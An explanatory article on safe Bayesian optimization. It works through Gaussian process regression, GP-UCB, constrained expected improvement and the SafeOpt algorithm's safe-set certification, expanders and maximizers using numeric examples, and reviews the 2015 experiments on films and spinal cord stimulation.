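# Safe Bayesian optimization: SafeOpt and the algorithms that followed it

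## What is safe Bayesian optimization, and how does it differ from constrained Bayesian optimization?

Safe Bayesian optimization is a family of methods for tuning a system by trial when a bad trial does damage. The methods search for the best values of a few parameters and learn only from noisy measurements of the settings they have tried. Every setting they try, not only the one they recommend at the end, must perform above a safety threshold. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) posed the problem in this form and gave the first algorithm for it, SafeOpt.

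Controller tuning is a common application. The controller for an axis motor in an industrial grinding machine has gains, numbers that set how strongly the motor reacts when the axis is off its target position or speed. Higher gains correct errors faster, but gains that are too high make the axis oscillate, which may damage the machine. *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2020) describes the tuning of two such gains on a real grinding machine. The nominal values were 20 for the position gain and 1 for the velocity gain, and the upper limits of the search, which came from a numerical model of the machine, were 52.5 and 6.

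Engineers often have no model good enough to supply such limits. Many possible controller gains for a robot's joints cause instability, violent overshoot or sustained motor saturation (*Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation*, 2026). A single trial on a physical plant may also take minutes and stress the hardware (*Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, 2024).

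### The black-box problem

Let $D$ be the set of possible settings and $f(x)$ the performance of setting $x$, with higher values better. Nobody has a formula for $f$. The only way to learn about it is to run the system at a chosen setting $x_t$ in round $t$ and record

$$y_t = f(x_t) + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is measurement noise. Such a function is a black box, and the task is to find its maximum in few trials. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, put the usual budget at anywhere from ten to a few thousand evaluations.

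*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the set-up with a cart that has to balance a pole while following jumps in its target position. Each trial is a 30-second run that yields a single cost, computed from the recorded motion and motor commands. The paper omits the equations of motion because the tuning method doesn't use them. Since the controller already has a sensible structure, typically fewer than ten parameters need tuning, and tens of experiments may be enough. Model-free deep reinforcement learning typically needs millions of interactions.

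Bayesian optimization repeatedly fits a statistical model to all trials so far, uses the model to choose the next setting, and runs that setting. The model is nearly always a Gaussian process. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 hardware studies and found one that used a different model.

### Gaussian process regression

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. For any finite group of settings, it treats the unknown values of $f$ as jointly normally distributed. A mean function, usually zero, and a kernel $k(x,x')$, which states how strongly the values at two settings are related, define it completely. After $t$ trials the distribution at any setting $x$, tried or untried, is again normal, with mean and variance

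$$\mu_t(x) = \mathbf{k}_t(x)^\top (\mathbf{K}_t + \sigma_n^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y}_t,$$

$$\sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_t(x)^\top (\mathbf{K}_t + \sigma_n^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}_t(x).$$

Here $\mathbf{y}_t$ is the list of measurements, $\mathbf{K}_t$ is the table of kernel values between all pairs of tried settings, $\mathbf{k}_t(x)$ is the list of kernel values between $x$ and each tried setting, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the noise. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements, in which nearby trials usually count most. The variance starts at its prior value $k(x,x)$ and shrinks near the trials. It depends on where the trials were, not on the measurements.

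With a single trial, the matrices are single numbers. This example has one gain, adjustable from 1 to 4, and a performance score scaled so that anything below 0 is unsafe. The kernel is the squared exponential, $k(x,x') = \exp(-(x-x')^2/2\ell^2)$, with length scale $\ell = 1$, and the noise variance is 0.1. A trial at gain 1 gives a score of 1.5. At gain 2 the kernel value is $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$, so the predicted mean is $0.61 \times 1.5/1.1 \approx 0.83$ and the variance is $1 - 0.61^2/1.1 \approx 0.67$. The same arithmetic gives the other rows.

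| Gain | Mean $\mu$ | Standard deviation $\sigma$ | $\mu - 2\sigma$ | $\mu + 2\sigma$ | Probability that the score is at least 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.36 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 1.97 | above 0.99 |
| 1.5 | 1.20 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 2.28 | 0.99 |
| 2.0 | 0.83 | 0.82 | −0.80 | 2.46 | 0.84 |
| 3.0 | 0.18 | 0.99 | −1.80 | 2.17 | 0.57 |

At gain 3, the trial at gain 1 has almost no influence, so the prediction is close to the prior, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

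These figures depend heavily on the kernel. With a length scale of 2 instead of 1, a gain of 2 would have the values that the table shows for a gain of 1.5. Its lower limit would rise from −0.80 to 0.12, so the same measurement would make this setting look safe instead of doubtful. The squared exponential kernel assumes very smooth functions. The Matérn family, a common alternative, has a parameter that allows rougher ones.

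### Two measures of smoothness

Safety proofs require a measure of how smooth $f$ itself is, and one such measure is the RKHS norm. Each kernel defines a set of functions called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which contains weighted sums of kernel bumps centred on different settings, and the limits of such sums. The norm $\|f\|_k$ measures how complex a function is relative to that kernel. It is larger when the function takes large values or changes quickly between settings where the kernel assigns high correlation. With the kernel from the example, a function can equal 0.5 at two settings half a unit apart with a norm of only 0.52. To change from 0.5 to −0.5 between the same two settings, it needs a norm of at least 2.06. Most safety proofs in this field assume a known upper bound on this norm. Such a bound is hard for an engineer to provide, because the norm doesn't correspond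 to any quantity that people measure on a machine.

The Lipschitz constant $L$ is easier to picture. It is a limit on the slope,

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\, d(x,x') \quad \text{for all } x, x',$$

where $d$ is the distance between settings. If a score cannot change by more than 1 per unit of gain, a setting with a true score of 1.5 guarantees a score of at least 0.5 at any setting one unit away. The condition is crude, because one number has to cover the steepest spot anywhere in the range. Srinivas, Krause and colleagues (2010), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, note that theory built on it alone gives performance bounds that degrade rapidly as parameters are added, whereas kernels can express finer grades of smoothness.

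### Confidence intervals and the choice of the next trial

The GP's mean and standard deviation give an interval for each setting,

$$\mu_{t-1}(x) \pm \beta_t\, \sigma_{t-1}(x),$$

whose width depends on the confidence scaling $\beta_t$. (Srinivas and colleagues and the SafeOpt paper write $\beta_t^{1/2}$ for the same multiplier, so their $\beta$ is the square of this one.) The table uses $\beta = 2$, which for one normally distributed value would cover about 95 percent of cases.

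*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) explains why a safety argument needs more than that. The intervals have to contain the true function at all settings and in all rounds at once, while the standard deviation describes uncertainty at one point. The machine's true performance function is also fixed, not drawn at random from the GP, so the only randomness lies in the data. A valid $\beta_t$ therefore has to account for how complex that function might be, and it does so through the bound on the RKHS norm.

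An acquisition rule turns the model into a decision about the next trial. It has to balance exploration, meaning trials where little is known, against exploitation, meaning trials where the model predicts good results. A standard choice is the Gaussian process upper confidence bound rule, GP-UCB, which Srinivas and colleagues analysed:

$$x_t = \arg\max_{x \in D}\; \mu_{t-1}(x) + \beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x).$$

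The rule picks the setting whose value could plausibly be highest, because its predicted mean is high or because its uncertainty is large. In the second case, the trial at least reduces that uncertainty.

Srinivas and colleagues measured the rule by its cumulative regret $R_T$, the sum over $T$ trials of the shortfall $f(x^*) - f(x_t)$ from the best possible value. For a finite set of settings and a function drawn from the GP, they proved that with high probability

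$$R_T \le \beta_T \sqrt{C_1\, T\, \gamma_T},$$

where $C_1$ depends only on the noise and $\gamma_T$ is the information gain, the most that $T$ observations can reveal about $f$ under the chosen kernel. For common kernels $\gamma_T$ grows slowly enough that the average shortfall per trial goes to zero. They also proved a bound of this kind for fixed functions with a limited RKHS norm.

None of this restricts any single trial. In the example, GP-UCB with $\beta = 2$ picks gain 2 because it has the highest upper limit, 2.46. Under the model, that setting has a 16 percent chance of being unsafe. The rule does not use the lower limit of −0.80, and its long-run guarantee would still hold after a low score because it concerns the average over many trials.

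Sui and colleagues saw the consequence in a test on film ratings, with the average rating as the threshold. They started from *Return of the Jedi*, which a user had rated 5 out of 5. GP-UCB then chose *Star Wars*, *Men in Black*, *A Close Shave* and *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, the last of which fell below the threshold. A bad film choice annoys the viewer. They also applied the algorithms to data on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord in injured rats, where bad configurations are often painful and set back rehabilitation. GP-UCB soon violated the threshold there too.

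### The safe problem

Write $g(x)$ for the quantity that has to stay within limits, such as a margin to the maximum motor current, and $h$ for the safety threshold. Safe Bayesian optimization is the problem

$$\text{maximize } f(x) \quad \text{while} \quad g(x_t) \ge h \ \text{ for every round } t = 1, 2, \dots$$

Both functions are unknown, so the set of safe settings is also unknown. In the original SafeOpt paper, $f$ and $g$ are the same function, so performance must never fall below a minimum, as in the gain example. Other applications have many safety functions. *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2022) describes tuning up to 16 parameters under 224 constraints on two research accelerators in Switzerland, where signals such as beam losses have to stay within bounds during tuning.

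The subscript $t$ in $g(x_t)$ means that the condition applies to every setting the algorithm tries, including those tried only for information. With noisy data, no algorithm can be certain of meeting it, so the usual aim is for all trials to be safe together with probability at least $1-\delta$, for a small $\delta$ that the user picks. A separate guarantee for each trial would be much weaker. If each trial had an independent 5 percent risk of being unsafe, a run of 50 trials would be entirely safe only about 8 percent of the time.

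Definitions also differ on whether the limit applies to the true value or to the noisy measurement. Sui and colleagues require the noise-free $f(x_t)$ to stay above $h$, so a measurement that falls below $h$ only because of sensor noise is not a violation. Stenger and colleagues apply the constraint to the noisy outcome of each experiment. This is stricter, and it fits cases where the fluctuation is physical, such as a reactor that actually overheats in one run out of many.

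### Constrained Bayesian optimization

An older line of work attaches the constraint to the final answer only. Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, explain it with a food company that wants to cut the calories in a cookie while at least 95 percent of tasters still like it. Nobody knows beforehand which recipes will pass, and each recipe needs a taste test. A recipe that fails has cost the company an afternoon and some flour, and has taught it something about which recipes people dislike. In general form, with several constraints $g_k(x) \ge 0$, the problem is to optimize the expected objective subject to

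$$\Pr\big(g_k(x) \ge 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

at the recommended solution.

The usual acquisition rule extends expected improvement (EI), the average amount by which a new trial would beat the best value so far, $f^+$, with failures to beat it counted as zero:

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big(\max(0,\, f(x) - f^+)\big) = \sigma(x)\big(z\,\Phi(z) + \phi(z)\big), \qquad z = \frac{\mu(x) - f^+}{\sigma(x)},$$

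where $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal. (The original papers minimize, which flips the signs.) Gardner, Kusner and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Inequality Constraints*, derived the constrained version in a few steps. They let $f^+$ be the best value among the feasible trials, and they multiplied the improvement by an indicator that is 1 if the setting satisfies the constraint and 0 if it does not. They then took the expectation. Because they modelled the objective and the constraint as independent, the expectation splits into a product, and with $K$ independent constraints it becomes

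$$a(x) = \mathrm{EI}(x) \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr\big(g_k(x) \ge 0\big).$$

Gelbart and colleagues arrived at the same formula in the same year. *Predictive Entropy Search for Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (2015) traces the formula to work by Schonlau and colleagues in 1998.

The product makes risky settings less attractive but does not rule them out. Suppose the table above describes a safety measurement $g$, with a second GP for the performance $f$. Gain 1.5 has a 99 percent chance of meeting the limit and gain 2 has an 84 percent chance. The rule will still choose gain 2 over gain 1.5 once its expected improvement is about 17 percent larger. Gain 3 has a 43 percent chance of breaking the limit, and the rule will choose it over gain 1.5 once its expected improvement is 72 percent larger. A large enough expected improvement outweighs any probability of violation below 100 percent.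 This is sensible when a violation means only that the trial brings no improvement. The indicator encodes this assumption by giving an infeasible trial a score of zero, the same as a feasible trial that brings no improvement.

Before any feasible setting is known, there is no $f^+$ to improve on, so Gelbart and colleagues drop the first factor and try the setting with the highest probability of meeting the constraints. If a trial fails, that probability drops for nearby settings and the search moves elsewhere. The method thus uses constraint violations to locate the feasible region.

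Gardner and colleagues counted how often this happens. In a two-parameter simulation, 14 of 30 trials broke the constraint, compared with 22 of 30 when settings were drawn uniformly at random. The 14 lay close to the best feasible setting or at an optimum just outside the permitted region. They also tuned a fast approximate search for similar data points on eight datasets, minimizing search time without reducing classification accuracy. Between 54 and 97 percent of the trials on each dataset were infeasible, a higher share than under random sampling on six of the eight. The method still found faster settings than random sampling on average on all eight, and on one of them the speed-up was 18.6-fold compared with 9.7-fold. Search time tended to fall right up to the edge of the feasible region, so the method had to test both sides of the edge to locate it. Gardner and colleagues consider this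 a strength, since the model learns from infeasible trials where the constraint lies. On a grinding machine, the same behaviour would concentrate trials around the gains at which the axis starts to oscillate.

### Which problem fits which task

Kim and colleagues distinguish feasibility constraints from safety constraints by the consequences of violating them. A setting that violates a feasibility constraint is useless in practice but has no serious consequences, whereas violating a safety constraint breaks equipment or hurts someone. One task may have both kinds of constraint, and a setting can satisfy one kind while violating the other.

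Constrained Bayesian optimization is the right tool when a failed trial does no more harm than an ordinary one, as in simulations and most software tuning. Gelbart and colleagues tuned a neural network whose training diverged under some settings, but a diverged run wasted only computing time. The method also suits some physical systems, if something reliably stops a bad trial before it does harm. For example, the work on robot joints mentioned earlier combines stability checks with a detector that stops diverging runs.

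Safe Bayesian optimization is easiest to justify when a violation would do serious harm and nobody knows in advance where the limit lies. Gelbart and colleagues give the example of chemical reagents that explode in certain combinations, and note that no one wants to find that boundary by trial and error. They propose giving the algorithm a list of the forbidden combinations, which works because chemists already have one. When no such list exists, as with a new patient or an unfamiliar machine, the algorithm has to infer the boundary from trials on the safe side of it.

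A constrained search can try any setting, so it may discover a good region far from its starting point, whereas a safe search can only get there through settings it has judged safe, and sometimes there is no such route. On a simulator, where failures do no harm, a safe method restricts the search without any benefit. Some problems fall between the two and allow a fixed number of failures. Kim and colleagues write this as a budget, and strict safety is the case where the budget is zero.

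### Why a safe seed and a smoothness assumption are unavoidable

Sui and colleagues call the safe problem "hopeless" without prior assumptions. With no data before the first trial, the GP in the example gives every setting a 50 percent chance of scoring above 0, so no setting passes any reasonable test of safety. Somebody therefore has to supply a safe seed $S_0$, one or more settings known to be safe. In practice, this is often the setting the machine already uses. Newer methods keep this requirement. For example, *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) models uncertainty differently but still assumes a non-empty safe seed.

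A seed alone would leave the search stuck where it began. If the value at one setting implied nothing about the value at its neighbour, a thousand trials on the seed would not make any other setting less of a gamble. Some assumption has to carry information from tried settings to untried ones, and both the Lipschitz constant and the kernel with its norm bound do so. With noise-free measurements and a Lipschitz constant, a setting $x$ is certainly safe if some tried setting $x'$ satisfies

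$$g(x') - L\,d(x',x) \ge h.$$

Suppose $L = 1$, $h = 0$ and the true value at gain 1 is 1.5. Every gain up to 2.5 is then safe. If a trial at 2.5 gives 0.6, the safe range extends to 3.1, and if a trial at 3.1 gives 0.2, it extends to 3.3. The steps get shorter as the function nears the threshold. If the function dips below 0 at gain 3.4 and climbs to 2 at gain 6, the search will never reach the better setting, because no chain of safe steps crosses the dip. A safe algorithm can therefore only look for the reachable optimum, which is the best setting in the region it can certify step by step from the seed. When measurements are noisy, the algorithm uses the lower end of the confidence interval in place of $g(x')$, which makes the steps even shorter.

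The choice of seed can therefore affect the final result. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a study of mobile networks, warns that if the seed is poorly chosen and exploration is cautious, the algorithm may never leave the initial region and so settle on the best setting inside it.

The smoothness assumption is the harder of the two to justify. An engineer can usually name one safe setting, but no finite set of safe measurements can rule out a narrow drop below the threshold between two measured settings, because a function with a larger $L$ or a larger norm could pass through the same points and still have that drop. The bound on $L$ or the norm has to come from outside the trials, from physics, a simulator or experience with similar machines. If the bound is too small, the algorithm may certify an unsafe setting.

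## How does SafeOpt decide what is safe to try?

SafeOpt extends the set of safe settings outwards from the seed. It certifies a new setting if performance would stay above the threshold even after falling from a certified setting's level as steeply as the Lipschitz constant allows. Among the certified settings that could extend the safe set or be the best, it then tries the most uncertain one. Sui and colleagues repeat these steps in a loop, and later methods keep the same outline. Stenger and colleagues describe safe Bayesian optimization in general as determining a safe set, optimizing an acquisition rule inside it to choose a setting, and running that setting.

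The user supplies a finite list $D$ of settings, a kernel and noise level for the GP, the Lipschitz constant $L$, the threshold $h$ for the performance $f$, the safe seed $S_0$ and a way to compute the confidence scaling $\beta_t$.

### Confidence intervals that can only shrink

In round $t$ the GP gives every setting its confidence interval $Q_t(x) = \mu_{t-1}(x) \pm \beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)$. SafeOpt does not use this interval directly. It keeps only the part that agrees with all earlier intervals,

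$$C_t(x) = C_{t-1}(x) \cap Q_t(x),$$

and takes the lower limit $\ell_t(x)$, the upper limit $u_t(x)$ and the width $w_t(x) = u_t(x) - \ell_t(x)$ from $C_t(x)$. At the start, $C_0(x)$ runs from $h$ to infinity for each seed and covers all real numbers for every other setting. (The paper's pseudocode numbers the GP intervals one round differently from its text. The formulas here follow the text.)

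The intersection matters because the GP's own intervals can move in either direction. A low measurement pulls the mean down, and $\beta_t$ usually grows from round to round. Suppose the interval at some setting ran from 1.2 to 1.8 and the GP now gives 0.9 to 1.6. The intersection runs from 1.2 to 1.6, so the lower limit stays at 1.2. Because lower limits never fall, SafeOpt never removes a setting from the safe set. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extends the algorithm to several constraints, and its proofs need this property.

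Intersecting does not reduce the confidence level. Whenever the intervals of all rounds contain the true function, their intersection contains it too.

The drawback is that SafeOpt cannot correct a wrong limit. If the earlier lower limit of 1.2 was too high, the algorithm still keeps it over the later 0.9, which may be more accurate. If two intervals at the same setting do not overlap, at least one of them must miss the true value, but the pseudocode has no step for this case. Likewise, because the seeds' intervals start at $h$, no measurement can push a seed's lower limit below the threshold, even if the seed is unsafe. The paper describes the seed set as containing at least one safe setting, but its theorem requires every setting in the set to be safe.

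### The certification rule

The new safe set is

$$S_t = \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \big\{\, x' \in D \ :\ \ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h \,\big\}.$$

Once SafeOpt has certified a setting $x$ as safe, it also certifies every setting within $(\ell_t(x) - h)/L$ of $x$. This distance grows with the lower limit $\ell_t(x)$ and shrinks as the Lipschitz constant $L$ increases.

Consider an example with six settings, numbered 0 to 5 and one unit apart, where the safety threshold is $h = 0$, the Lipschitz constant is $L = 1$ and setting 2 is the seed. Before any trial, the lower limit at setting 2 equals the threshold, so SafeOpt can certify only that setting and has to try it first. Suppose that trial narrows the interval for setting 2's value to between 1.2 and 1.8. Settings 1 and 3 are one unit away, so their values are at least $1.2 - 1 = 0.2$, and SafeOpt certifies both. Settings 0 and 4 are two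 units away, so their values could be as low as $1.2 - 2 = -0.8$, and SafeOpt still can't try them.

The safety argument takes one line. If the confidence intervals hold and $L$ is large enough, every certified setting $x'$ satisfies

$$f(x') \ \ge\ f(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ \ge\ \ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ \ge\ h.$$

The Lipschitz condition gives the first inequality, the confidence interval gives the second, and the certification rule gives the third. This safety argument holds whichever certified setting the algorithm tries next, so the rest of SafeOpt affects only how fast the search goes and how good a setting it finds.

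Suppose the GP's own intervals for the new settings are −0.1 to 1.9 at setting 1 and 0.1 to 2.6 at setting 3. Setting 1 is certified even though its interval extends below the threshold, because the Lipschitz bound from setting 2 rules out any value below 0.2. SafeOpt doesn't copy that bound into the interval at 1, so the interval is wider than it needs to be. An uncertified setting doesn't become safe just because its own lower limit is above $h$. The 2015 paper mentions a variant that would accept such a setting, and Fiedler and colleagues note that a version relying on the GP's limits alone has become particularly popular in robotics.

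### Expanders: settings that could extend the safe set

To find the expanders, SafeOpt reuses the certification inequality with the upper limit in place of the lower one. For each certified setting it counts

$$g_t(x) = \Big|\big\{\, x' \in D \setminus S_t \ :\ u_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h \,\big\}\Big|,$$

and the expanders are the certified settings with a count above zero:

$$G_t = \{\, x \in S_t \ :\ g_t(x) > 0 \,\}.$$

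The count assumes the best case. As long as the intervals hold, trials at $x$ can raise its lower limit, but never above its present upper limit. If even a lower limit that high would not certify any new settings, more trials at $x$ cannot directly extend the safe set. This optimism is safe because the rule selects only among settings that are already certified.

In the example, setting 1 has an upper limit of 1.9. Setting 0 is uncertified and one unit away, and $1.9 - 1 = 0.9$ is above the threshold, so setting 1 is an expander. Setting 3 has an upper limit of 2.6 and could certify both 4 and 5, since $2.6 - 1 = 1.6$ and $2.6 - 2 = 0.6$. Setting 2 has an upper limit of 1.8 and its nearest uncertified neighbours are two units away, so it is not an expander, because $1.8 - 2 = -0.2$ is below the threshold. The count is one for setting 1 and two for setting 3, but SafeOpt only checks whether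 each count is above zero.

The rule compares every certified setting with every uncertified one. On a grid of 2,500 settings, this can mean almost 1.6 million pairs per round, which is one reason the algorithm needs a finite and fairly short list of settings.

### Maximizers: settings that could be the best

The maximizers are

$$M_t = \Big\{\, x \in S_t \ :\ u_t(x) \ge \max_{x' \in S_t} \ell_t(x') \,\Big\}.$$

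The right-hand side of the inequality is the highest lower limit in the safe set, so the intervals guarantee that at least one safe setting performs that well. A setting whose upper limit is below that value cannot be the best, so SafeOpt stops considering it as a candidate. In the example, the highest lower limit is 1.2, at setting 2. The upper limits of the three certified settings are 1.9, 1.8 and 2.6, so all three are still maximizers.

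While the safe set stays the same, both groups can only lose members, because upper limits fall and the best lower limit rises. When SafeOpt certifies new settings, they have wide intervals, and the groups may grow again. Sui and colleagues divide a run into stages, each ending when the safe set expands, and base their convergence proof on these stages.

### The next trial

SafeOpt pools the expanders and maximizers and picks the setting with the widest interval:

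$$x_t = \arg\max_{x \in G_t \cup M_t} w_t(x).$$

SafeOpt has no parameter for balancing extending the safe set against finding the best setting inside it. A high predicted mean favours a setting only by helping it qualify for $M_t$. In the example, the interval widths are 2.0 at setting 1, 0.6 at setting 2 and 2.5 at setting 3, so SafeOpt tries setting 3. If the trial narrows that interval to between 1.5 and 2.1, setting 4 becomes safe because $1.5 - 1 = 0.5$, but setting 5 does not because $1.5 - 2 = -0.5$.

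The table continues the run, assuming an interval of −0.4 to 2.2 at setting 4 when SafeOpt certifies that setting. For simplicity, each trial changes only the interval at the setting tried, though a real GP would usually narrow the neighbouring intervals too.

| Round | Certified | Expanders | Maximizers | Setting tried | Its interval afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 to 1.8 |
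| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 1.5 to 2.1 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 2, 3 | | |

After the trial in round 3, the lower limit at setting 4 is 0.6, which is too low to certify setting 5. The upper limit is 0.9, so no further trial at setting 4 could certify it either, and setting 4 is not an expander. It is not a maximizer, because its upper limit is below setting 3's lower limit of 1.5. SafeOpt therefore stops trying setting 4 and in round 4 goes back to setting 1, whose wide interval has not changed since round 2. Until this trial, setting 1 could have been better than setting 3 or allowed SafeOpt to certify setting 0, but its value also turns out to be poor.

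SafeOpt tries only expanders and maximizers, which takes fewer trials than the simpler rule of trying the most uncertain setting in the whole safe set. Berkenkamp and colleagues reject the simpler rule because it uses trials to learn the entire function, including parts that have no bearing on the optimum or on the edge of the safe set.

They also note that for many common kernels the most uncertain settings lie on the edge of the safe set, so the search at first consists almost entirely of expansion. Once measurements near the edge come close to the threshold, the algorithm alternates between expanding and refining. An adapted version followed a similar pattern in their tests on a small quadrotor, where it tuned two gains of the position controller over 30 flights. It began with settings close to the seed, moved on to widely spaced ones as the safe set grew, and finished with a finer search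 around the best values. None of the flights fell below the safety threshold.

### When to stop and what to recommend

The user can choose an accuracy $\epsilon$ and end the search when

$$\max_{x \in G_t \cup M_t} w_t(x) \le \epsilon.$$

At that point SafeOpt has estimated, to within $\epsilon$, the value of every setting that still matters. The algorithm uses $\epsilon$ nowhere else, so a user with a fixed number of trials can leave it out and stop after the last trial.

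The recommendation is the certified setting with the highest lower limit:

$$\hat{x}_t = \arg\max_{x \in S_t} \ell_t(x).$$

A single lucky measurement can raise a setting's mean while its interval stays wide. The lower limit is less sensitive to this, and it is the performance the user can count on. In round 5 of the example, the two settings still under consideration have intervals 0.6 wide. If $\epsilon = 0.7$, the search stops in that round and recommends setting 3, with a guaranteed value of 1.5. Under the conditions of the convergence theorem, the recommended setting's value is within $\epsilon$ of the reachable optimum.

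Setting 5 might still be better, because its neighbour's interval and the Lipschitz constant together allow any value between −0.4 and 1.9. Trying it could be unsafe, so SafeOpt stops without doing so.

These last steps have changed little in ten years. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) computes the confidence intervals in a new way to cover more kinds of measurement noise. Its algorithm still tries the setting with the widest interval among expanders and maximizers, stops when that width falls below a tolerance, and recommends the setting with the highest lower limit.

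### Why GP-UCB inside the safe set can get stuck

Since the certification rule alone provides the safety, one could drop the expanders and maximizers and apply GP-UCB to the certified settings only. Sui and colleagues call this SAFE-UCB and use it as a comparison. It is as safe as SafeOpt because both certify settings in the same way. However, it doesn't favor settings that could expand the safe set, so it can neglect a mediocre setting at the edge even when trying that setting is the only way to reach a better region.

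Take the six settings again, with a different performance function. Settings 0 to 3 are certified. Setting 1 is well explored, with an interval from 1.9 to 2.1. Setting 3, at the edge, has an interval from 0.4 to 1.7, and the upper limits at settings 0 and 2 are 1.7 and 1.8. SAFE-UCB picks setting 1 because it has the highest upper limit. The trial confirms a value near 2.0, which is still above every other upper limit, so SAFE-UCB keeps picking setting 1. The interval at setting 3 barely changes, its lower limit never gets high enough to certify setting 4, and the safe set stops growing. If $\beta_t$ increases over time, the upper limit at setting 3 will slowly rise and SAFE-UCB may eventually try it, but this can take far more trials than the user can run.

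In the same situation, SafeOpt tries setting 3. This setting is not a maximizer, because its upper limit of 1.7 is below setting 1's lower limit of 1.9, but it is an expander, because $1.7 - 1 = 0.7$ would be enough to certify setting 4. The only other candidate is setting 1, and SafeOpt prefers setting 3 because its interval has a width of 1.3, compared with 0.2 for setting 1. If the interval at setting 3 narrows to between 1.1 and 1.5, SafeOpt can certify setting 4. If setting 4 has a value of 2.0 and setting 5 a value of 2.8, SafeOpt can then find both, while SAFE-UCB keeps repeating setting 1.

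Another way to avoid the problem is to expand the safe set in a separate phase. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) first draws random trials from the seed until the safe set has grown far enough, then applies an upper-confidence rule inside it. The SafeOpt software library, which grew out of the quadrotor work, still offers the plain shortcut as an option that users can switch on, according to its documentation.

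### The 2015 experiments

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with SAFE-UCB and with unrestricted GP-UCB on artificial functions and two real datasets. They report the results in graphs, histograms and verbal descriptions, without exact figures for regret, the share of unsafe trials or the share of the safe region that each algorithm explored.

The artificial test used 100 random functions drawn from a GP with a squared exponential kernel. Each function had two inputs between 0 and 1, on a grid of 50 × 50 points. For each function, 100 random safe points served as separate seeds, which makes 10,000 starting situations. SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB ran for 100 rounds from each. The measure was the gap between the best value tried so far and the best value reachable from the seed.

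On average, SafeOpt had a smaller gap to the reachable optimum than SAFE-UCB. The paper explains that SAFE-UCB sometimes failed to expand from poor settings just above the threshold and got stuck at a local optimum. GP-UCB had a negative gap because it could cross unsafe regions and find values better than the reachable optimum. Some of its trials were unsafe, whereas the paper calls unsafe trials "very unlikely" for SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB.

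This test shows that the expanders serve their purpose, but it is weak evidence about safety. The functions came from the same GP that the algorithms used as their model, and the Lipschitz constant came from the gradients of sample functions drawn from it. The authors chose this match to check the theory under its own assumptions, but a user with a new machine has no such sample functions from which to estimate the constant. The histograms also pool trials across runs, while SafeOpt's guarantee applies to whole runs, so they don't show whether a small share of unsafe trials was spread over many runs or concentrated in a few. Fiedler and colleagues add that the paper does not report its precise settings, and they infer from its descriptions that it used a rule of thumb for the confidence intervals instead of the $\beta_t$ from the theorem.

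The second test used MovieLens-100k, a data set with ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. Sui and colleagues set some users aside for testing and used the other users' ratings to compute 20 numbers describing each film and 20 describing each user's taste. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products predicts the user's rating of the film. They used the distribution of tastes among the training users as the prior for a new user, so the new user's ratings are modeled as a GP with a linear kernel. The algorithms could recommend only films that the test user had rated, and they received that rating as feedback. Each ran for 300 rounds.

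Ratings take only whole values from 1 to 5, so all three algorithms soon found a top-rated film, and regret did not distinguish them. The comparison was therefore based on how much of the reachable set each algorithm explored before its first unsafe recommendation. GP-UCB made one much sooner than the other two. When the runs continued after a violation, GP-UCB covered nearly the whole reachable set, but the films it recommended had a lower average rating and more variation. SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB made unsafe recommendations "only very rarely". For the user whose seed was *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt chose *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, while SAFE-UCB chose *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Star Wars*, *Star Trek* and *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. All eight choices scored above the threshold. Over the whole test, SafeOpt reached a slightly larger set of films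 than SAFE-UCB.

SafeOpt did worse in a later test with film recommendations. Researchers at King's College London report that its recommendations did not meet the safety requirement, and that it reached a target level of reliability only when the measurement noise was strong enough. This result is hard to compare with the 2015 one without the exact violation rates from 2015. The film test also may not meet the theory's assumptions, because nothing ensures that one person's ratings follow a linear model with 20 factors.

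The last data set came from spinal cord stimulation in injured rats. Sensors recorded the activity that each stimulation triggered in the muscles of the lower limbs. The clinical aim is to find the electrode configuration that produces the strongest response, without using configurations whose response falls below a threshold. Four numbers give the positions of the positive and negative electrodes in each configuration. The data covered 351 stimulations with 126 distinct configurations. The kernel fitted to them was a squared exponential with a separate length scale for each of the four numbers.

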